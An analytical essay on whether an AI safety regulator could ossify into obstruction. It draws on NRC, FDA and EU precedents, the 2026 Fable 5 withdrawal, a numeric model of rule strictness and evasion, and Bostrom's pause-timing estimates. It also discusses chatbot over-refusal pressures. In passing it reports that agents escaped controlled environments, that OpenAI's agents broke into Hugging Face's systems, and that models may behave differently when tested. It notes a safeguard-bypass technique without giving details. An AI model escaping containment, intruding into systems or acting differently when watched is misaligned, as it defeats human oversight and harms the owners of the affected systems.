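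Unlike public regulators, developers lose customers when their systems refuse too much. A chatbot user sees a refusal at once and can complain or leave. Harmful answers are harder for developers to notice, because a user who wanted one has no reason to report it. If developers learned only from their users, their systems would probably drift towards answering requests they should refuse.

Outside pressure, however, pushes developers toward more refusals. Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026) describes new restrictions that OpenAI announced under pressure from regulators, the media and campaign groups. ChatGPT will no longer discuss details such as the weapons used in mass attacks, which it used to treat fairly freely as history, and it can end conversations that keep returning to violence. Chip.pl suspects that OpenAI mainly wants legal protection. Developers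 evidently respond to blame much as officials do. Competition also does little to reduce excessive refusals for specialists such as biologists, because there are too few of them for a developer to lose much if they leave.

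## Whether an institution guarding against AI catastrophe could decay into obstruction

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI models and called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) "a great analogy". Critics of licensing accepted the analogy but saw it as a reason to oppose such an agency. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* argues that the NRC and the FDA became so cautious that they hold back the technologies they oversee, and that an AI agency would do the same.

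Such an agency would be a guardian, an institution with the power to block activities in order to prevent a catastrophe. It might waste benefits, as Reason fears, but it might also end up failing at its own task. The argument for that goes as follows:

1. People blame the guardian for disasters it allowed, but not for benefits it prevented.
2. The guardian therefore adds requirements after each scare and rarely removes any.
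3. As the requirements grow, developers gain more by evading the guardian or by persuading politicians to overrule it.
4. Developers are able to do both.
5. The risk that escapes outweighs the extra safety of the work that stays under control.

If all of this is true, the guardian prevents less harm than a milder one would have. Critics usually leave out the last step, but the conclusion depends on it, because a guardian that loses control of a tenth of all dangerous work but makes the rest much safer has still done well.

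### Who notices a refusal

The FDA is blamed more for approving a harmful drug than for refusing a useful one, largely because nobody can identify the patients whom the refused drug would have saved. A dispute in June 2026 suggests that the people harmed by a restriction on AI can be easier to identify. Three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from using it, including its own foreign employees. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. The company understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing the model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt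 all new model deployments".

The users knew what they had lost. Financial Express' *Why did US restrict Claude Fable?* describes developers who had already used the model for jobs that would normally take months. Users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to Schenck's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026).

A guardian that stopped a company from training a model would not face such users, and nobody could say which medicine the model would have helped to discover. Blame is therefore likely to be much more lopsided when a guardian blocks research than when it withdraws a product.

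The institution would also face heavy pressure from developers, who are few, rich and able to estimate their losses, and this could make it too lenient. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, draws on his experience with more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters gradually shed the public duties attached to their licences, and the licences came to protect their holders from competition. Altman and Microsoft's president have both asked for AI licensing, which is reason to suspect that large developers expect to benefit from it.

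### Whether requirements would accumulate

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, deny that regulation naturally moves in one direction. Carpenter is the political scientist who explained the FDA's delays by its concern for its reputation. The FDA has relaxed its evidence requirements, and in some fields now approves most or all new drugs on surrogate endpoints. European drug regulators were once laxer than the FDA, but many observers now consider them stricter. The NIH repeatedly loosened its gene-technology guidelines, which is another counterexample to the idea that regulation only tightens.

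NIH had experiments to justify loosening its rules, but Carpenter and Ezell explain why similar evidence would be hard to get for AI. Drug regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can count them in large trials. AI testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Similarly, regulators ran stress tests on financial firms before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests but differently in use.

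If a regulator cannot tell a safe model from one that hides its faults, it has little reason to drop any requirement. Some critics of a pause in AI development add that a rule requiring companies to prove their systems safe might be impossible to satisfy for decades. The risk that requirements will be added but not removed is therefore more serious for AI than it was for gene technology, even if the officials are entirely reasonable.

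Whether a temporary restriction ends also seems to depend on who wanted it. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 intended to resume them, and met within a year to decide how. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months. The suspension became part of a permanent phase-out, which many German voters had wanted for years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a government moratorium on AI is more likely to last too long if it results from a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.

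### Getting round a guardian

Strict rules reduced the number of reactors without leading people to build them secretly, because it is very hard to build a reactor outside the regulator's reach. Software is easier to copy and hide. The Brookings article describes a pirate radio station made from a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and predicts that unlicensed developers will use free, open AI models in much the same way. Carpenter and Ezell point out that users can also change an approved model's risks by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, without clearly creating a new product.

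Even known companies may not keep their promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies.

Training the most powerful models is much harder to hide because it requires enormous data centres. The companies that supply the computing power could detect it and tell the guardian. But any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach over time. Suppose that computing prices halve every two and a half years and that better methods halve the computing a model needs every nine months, roughly in line with estimates from the early 2020s. The cost of training a model with given abilities would then fall by more than two-thirds each year. A project that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million in under four years, and a guardian that watched only the largest data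 centres would no longer detect it.

A California bill shows how quickly a legal threshold can become outdated. In 2024 the legislature passed safety rules for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed the bill. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure excludes earlier research and equipment, but the bill would probably still have missed a model it was meant to cover. If the greatest dangers always come from the newest and most expensive models, however, an institution could leave cheaper ones unregulated and still control most of the risk.

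### Overruling it

Courts and politicians can also stop a safety regulator. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how companies might use administrative law or constitutional free speech protections to challenge an approval regime for AI. It supports restricting the release of dangerous models, but warns that lawmakers would have to design the rules carefully for them to survive in court.

American politicians have limited the power of federal AI evaluators in advance. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order that invited developers to share new models with federal evaluators. The Hoover Institution (2026) reports that participation was voluntary and that the order expressly said it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

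Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined the White House science office in 2025, thought the order created compulsory approval anyway. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay from later that month, he cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the apparent restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Fable case is weak evidence about the order, because the government acted under export-control law. But it shows that a government without a licensing agency can still block a model through an individual order, with little warning to the developer. Developers who defeat a licensing bill may therefore face less predictable control.

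### When stricter rules protect less

To see what the argument requires, suppose that all dangerous AI work would carry 100 units of risk without regulation. Moderate rules keep 90 percent of the work inside the regime and halve the risk of that work. Severe rules keep only 40 percent inside but cut its risk by 90 percent. The last two rows of the table change one assumption each.

| Rules | Risk inside | Risk outside | Total | Fall in risk |
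|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 45 | 10 | 55 | 45% |
| Severe | 4 | 60 | 64 | 36% |
| Severe, and escaped work becomes 50% riskier | 4 | 90 | 94 | 6% |
| Severe, and half of the departing work stops | 4 | 30 | 34 | 66% |

In the two basic cases, the overall fall in risk is the share of work inside the regime multiplied by the cut in that work's risk. The severe rules reduce risk more than the moderate ones only if more than half of the work stays inside, because a 90% cut applied to half of the work lowers overall risk by 45%, the same as the moderate rules.

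Work that escapes the rules could become riskier because secret projects have fewer outsiders checking them. If it became more than 1.6 times as risky, the severe rules would leave the world less safe than no rules. Moderate rules are less sensitive to this because little work escapes them, and they would still reduce total risk by 40 percent if that work became 50 percent riskier.

But developers who leave the regime may quit altogether, and this possibility greatly favours strict rules. If 40 percent of the work stays inside the regime, strict rules do better than moderate ones when more than 9 of the 60 departing units stop. The case for moderation therefore depends mainly on whether obstructed developers move elsewhere or quit. American utilities quit building reactors. AI companies could move more easily, but they would still need chips, electricity and investors.

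The guardian should also measure coverage by risk, not by the number of projects. If five companies account for 95 percent of the danger and cannot easily leave, the guardian can ignore thousands of small developers and still cover nearly all of the risk. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and a co-author (2025) favour regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. That would also spare the guardian many disputes about whether a modified model counts as new.

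These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how coverage changes as AI rules become stricter. The model shows only that the decay argument can be right and that modest changes in how developers respond can reverse its conclusion.

### A pause that works too well

The decay argument assumes that work will move outside a strict regime, but Bostrom also worries about a regime that leaves it nowhere to go. If a leading developer delays a release to take extra precautions, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last longer, and an effectively enforced international ban could last longest. Bostrom fears that such a ban might ossify into "permanent relinquishment" of advanced AI because development could not continue anywhere else.

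A temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares officials to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the date for lifting the ban arrives, they think "not today" and set another. Competition would normally end this procrastination, but a single world authority has no competitors.

His estimate of what people would lose through such delay depends on very optimistic assumptions about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing diseases and ageing. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. The threshold B/(B + H) gives the same answer, with a benefit of 1,360 extra years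 and a harm of 40 lost years.

Waiting makes an AI launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about three years, which brings the risk down to about 10 percent. On the same assumptions, an eight-year pause would leave people with a slightly shorter life expectancy than no pause, and a 30-year pause would reduce it by about 40 percent compared with the best delay. A pause that is sensible for three years could therefore become very harmful if nobody ends it.

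The result depends mostly on the assumption about lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold for launching now instead of never would fall from 97 to 33 percent. The calculation also counts only people alive today. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who gives equal weight to future generations, because extinction would prevent all those future lives. He leaves that perspective for later work, so a government that cares about future generations cannot use his model to decide how long to wait.

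Bostrom draws no firm policy from his models, but he prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. A guardian would need unusually good timing to carry this out, because it would have to permit years of work, halt an extremely valuable product when it was nearly ready, and then allow its release within months or a few years.

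In 2023, one critic of an AI pause guessed that there was a 10 to 50 percent chance of indefinite legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. That range is too wide to settle much, but the critic's argument about enforcement is more useful. As training becomes cheaper, a government would need ever closer surveillance to maintain a ban, and enforcing it for decades might take a worldwide police state. If that is right, people would evade any regime they could comfortably live under, and a regime strict enough to prevent evasion would be dangerous in itself and hard to remove.

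### When obstruction is the purpose

Some people want an institution that approves no advanced AI at all. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom describes them as believing that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present knowledge. On their view, the institution should obstruct until the safety problem is solved, so criticizing it for obstruction makes little sense.

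This reply follows from their estimate of the risk. If the chance of disaster is 99 percent, it exceeds even Bostrom's threshold of 97 percent, and refusing to launch is the better choice. People who think the chance is 10 percent will regard the same refusals as over-cautious. Evidence about how bureaucracies age cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about the probability of disaster.

Advocates of a halt still need to worry about evasion. If a single secret project could kill everyone, stopping 95 percent of the work would only delay the catastrophe. They propose restricting chips and research everywhere, so that developers facing a ban are more likely to quit than to relocate. But worldwide restrictions also involve the intrusive enforcement that critics fear.

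A halt also needs a way to end. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from genetically enhanced scientists. The institution enforcing the treaty would have to refuse everything for decades and then recognise when to stop. Officials who had spent their careers preventing AI would probably find that decision very hard. So advocates of a halt also have reason to fear ossification, though the danger comes later for them.

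### How far the comparison with reactors holds

After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC could tighten its rules for the other reactors. Regulators have learned much of what they know from accidents that society survived. Society might not get a second attempt after an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter forms of regulation before adopting anything like the FDA, but they acknowledge that the worst risks could create conditions that would be hard to escape. The possibility of irreversible harm strengthens the case for strict rules early on, but it also makes every leak more harmful, so it does not clearly favour either side of the strictness model.

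Rival states make national rules less effective. If half of the world's AI risk came from abroad, perfect rules at home could remove only the other half. Winter and Bullock think authoritarian states would almost certainly continue their research if democracies restricted theirs. Slow reactor licensing gave America's enemies little advantage, but politicians can present slow AI licensing as a threat to national security, which gives them a much stronger reason to override an AI regulator.

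Rivals can sometimes agree, however. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached a dangerous threshold, both governments might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle. Such a short, specific agreement requires less of both sides than a permanent ban, and its end date reduces the risk that it will become permanent.

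Speed is the clearest difference. OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue a significant standard, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and two newer versions within the next six months. A rule that described particular models would be obsolete before it took effect. Such slowness would barely matter if the law allowed AI work by default. But if the law required approval first, the institution would be judging new systems by tests designed for old ones, and developers would have good reason to complain.

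### Building capacity before writing rules

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), propose a policy they call radical optionality, which is meant to avoid both weak protection and early obstruction. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate well later. They argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will act too late. They think the stakes are high enough that such a measure would be worth its cost even if there were a 95 percent chance that the money was wasted.

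Their proposals mostly concern information. Developers would report safety tests to the government, outside auditors would check their claims, and the law would protect employees who disclosed serious dangers. The burden can be very small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Some rules would take effect only after a specified trigger, such as evidence of a dangerous capability.

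This plan accounts for several causes of obstruction. More staff would reduce the delays caused by staff shortages, which accounted for much of the waiting at the FDA before 1992. Officials who had already studied the models would be less likely to demand irrelevant evidence. Much of the necessary capacity is missing. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, but no comparable workforce examines AI.

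The plan may underestimate how slow agencies are. Winter and Bullock want regulators, not legislators, to define which models the law covers, because regulators can update a definition faster. They often can, but the US Agriculture Department took almost 12 years to revise its rules for genetically modified crops. If an agency can change the definition only through notice-and-comment rulemaking, followed by lawsuits, the definition might still lag far behind the technology.

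Another proposal from the institute would delay a rule until companies can comply cheaply. LawAI (2026) gives the example of a law that would take effect only once software could determine whether the law covered a model, with error rates of at most 1 percent and a price of no more than $10,000 per model. This should prevent premature and expensive rules, but the proposal's designers admit that an administration hostile to regulation could put off declaring the software good enough. A dangerous model could also arrive before cheap compliance software, since the two may depend on different abilities.

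Ball's preference for waiting has a similar weakness. He told 80,000 Hours that his main concern was locking society into a poor arrangement. Early rules can do that, and Winter and Bullock agree that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect. But companies, data centres and military programmes also create interests that resist later rules, so waiting keeps options open only if the government will still be able to use them.

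### Rules that gave way early

By December 2026, AI rules had mostly loosened or stayed weak without ever becoming a heavy burden. The EU's duties for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, a law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products. Slow procedure played a part, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Companies had also complained about the expected burden. But the EU loosened these rules before any company had to follow them, so it was not reacting to duties that had accumulated over decades.

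Anthropic also loosened its voluntary rules. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge by one company is a much weaker institution than a public regulator, and Anthropic could change it without anyone else's approval. Competition is enough to explain the change. Bostrom had described a pause by a leading developer as self-limiting, and Anthropic dropped its pledge before any long pause had taken place.

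In September 2026 Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Several AI developers had already disclosed that their agents had escaped from controlled environments. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports from companies had proven insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting of incidents and the power to investigate them, neither of which the accord provided.

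These events leave open whether an institution guarding against AI catastrophe could become obstructive, because none existed long enough to test this and the EU's duties mainly concerned ordinary harms. They do contradict the idea that safety rules fail mainly because they first grow too strict. Competition, expected costs and political hostility were enough to weaken the rules at the start. For now, the more immediate risk is that AI institutions will have too little power to prevent a disaster.

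The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how quickly this could change. A government that had promised not to license models blocked one within days when officials became alarmed. After a serious accident, frightened legislators might hurriedly create a strict regulator with few staff and no tested way to lift its restrictions. Winter and Bullock warn that a lack of preparation could produce "hamfisted and overly harsh regulation". In that case, the weakness of today's institutions would be one cause of later obstruction.
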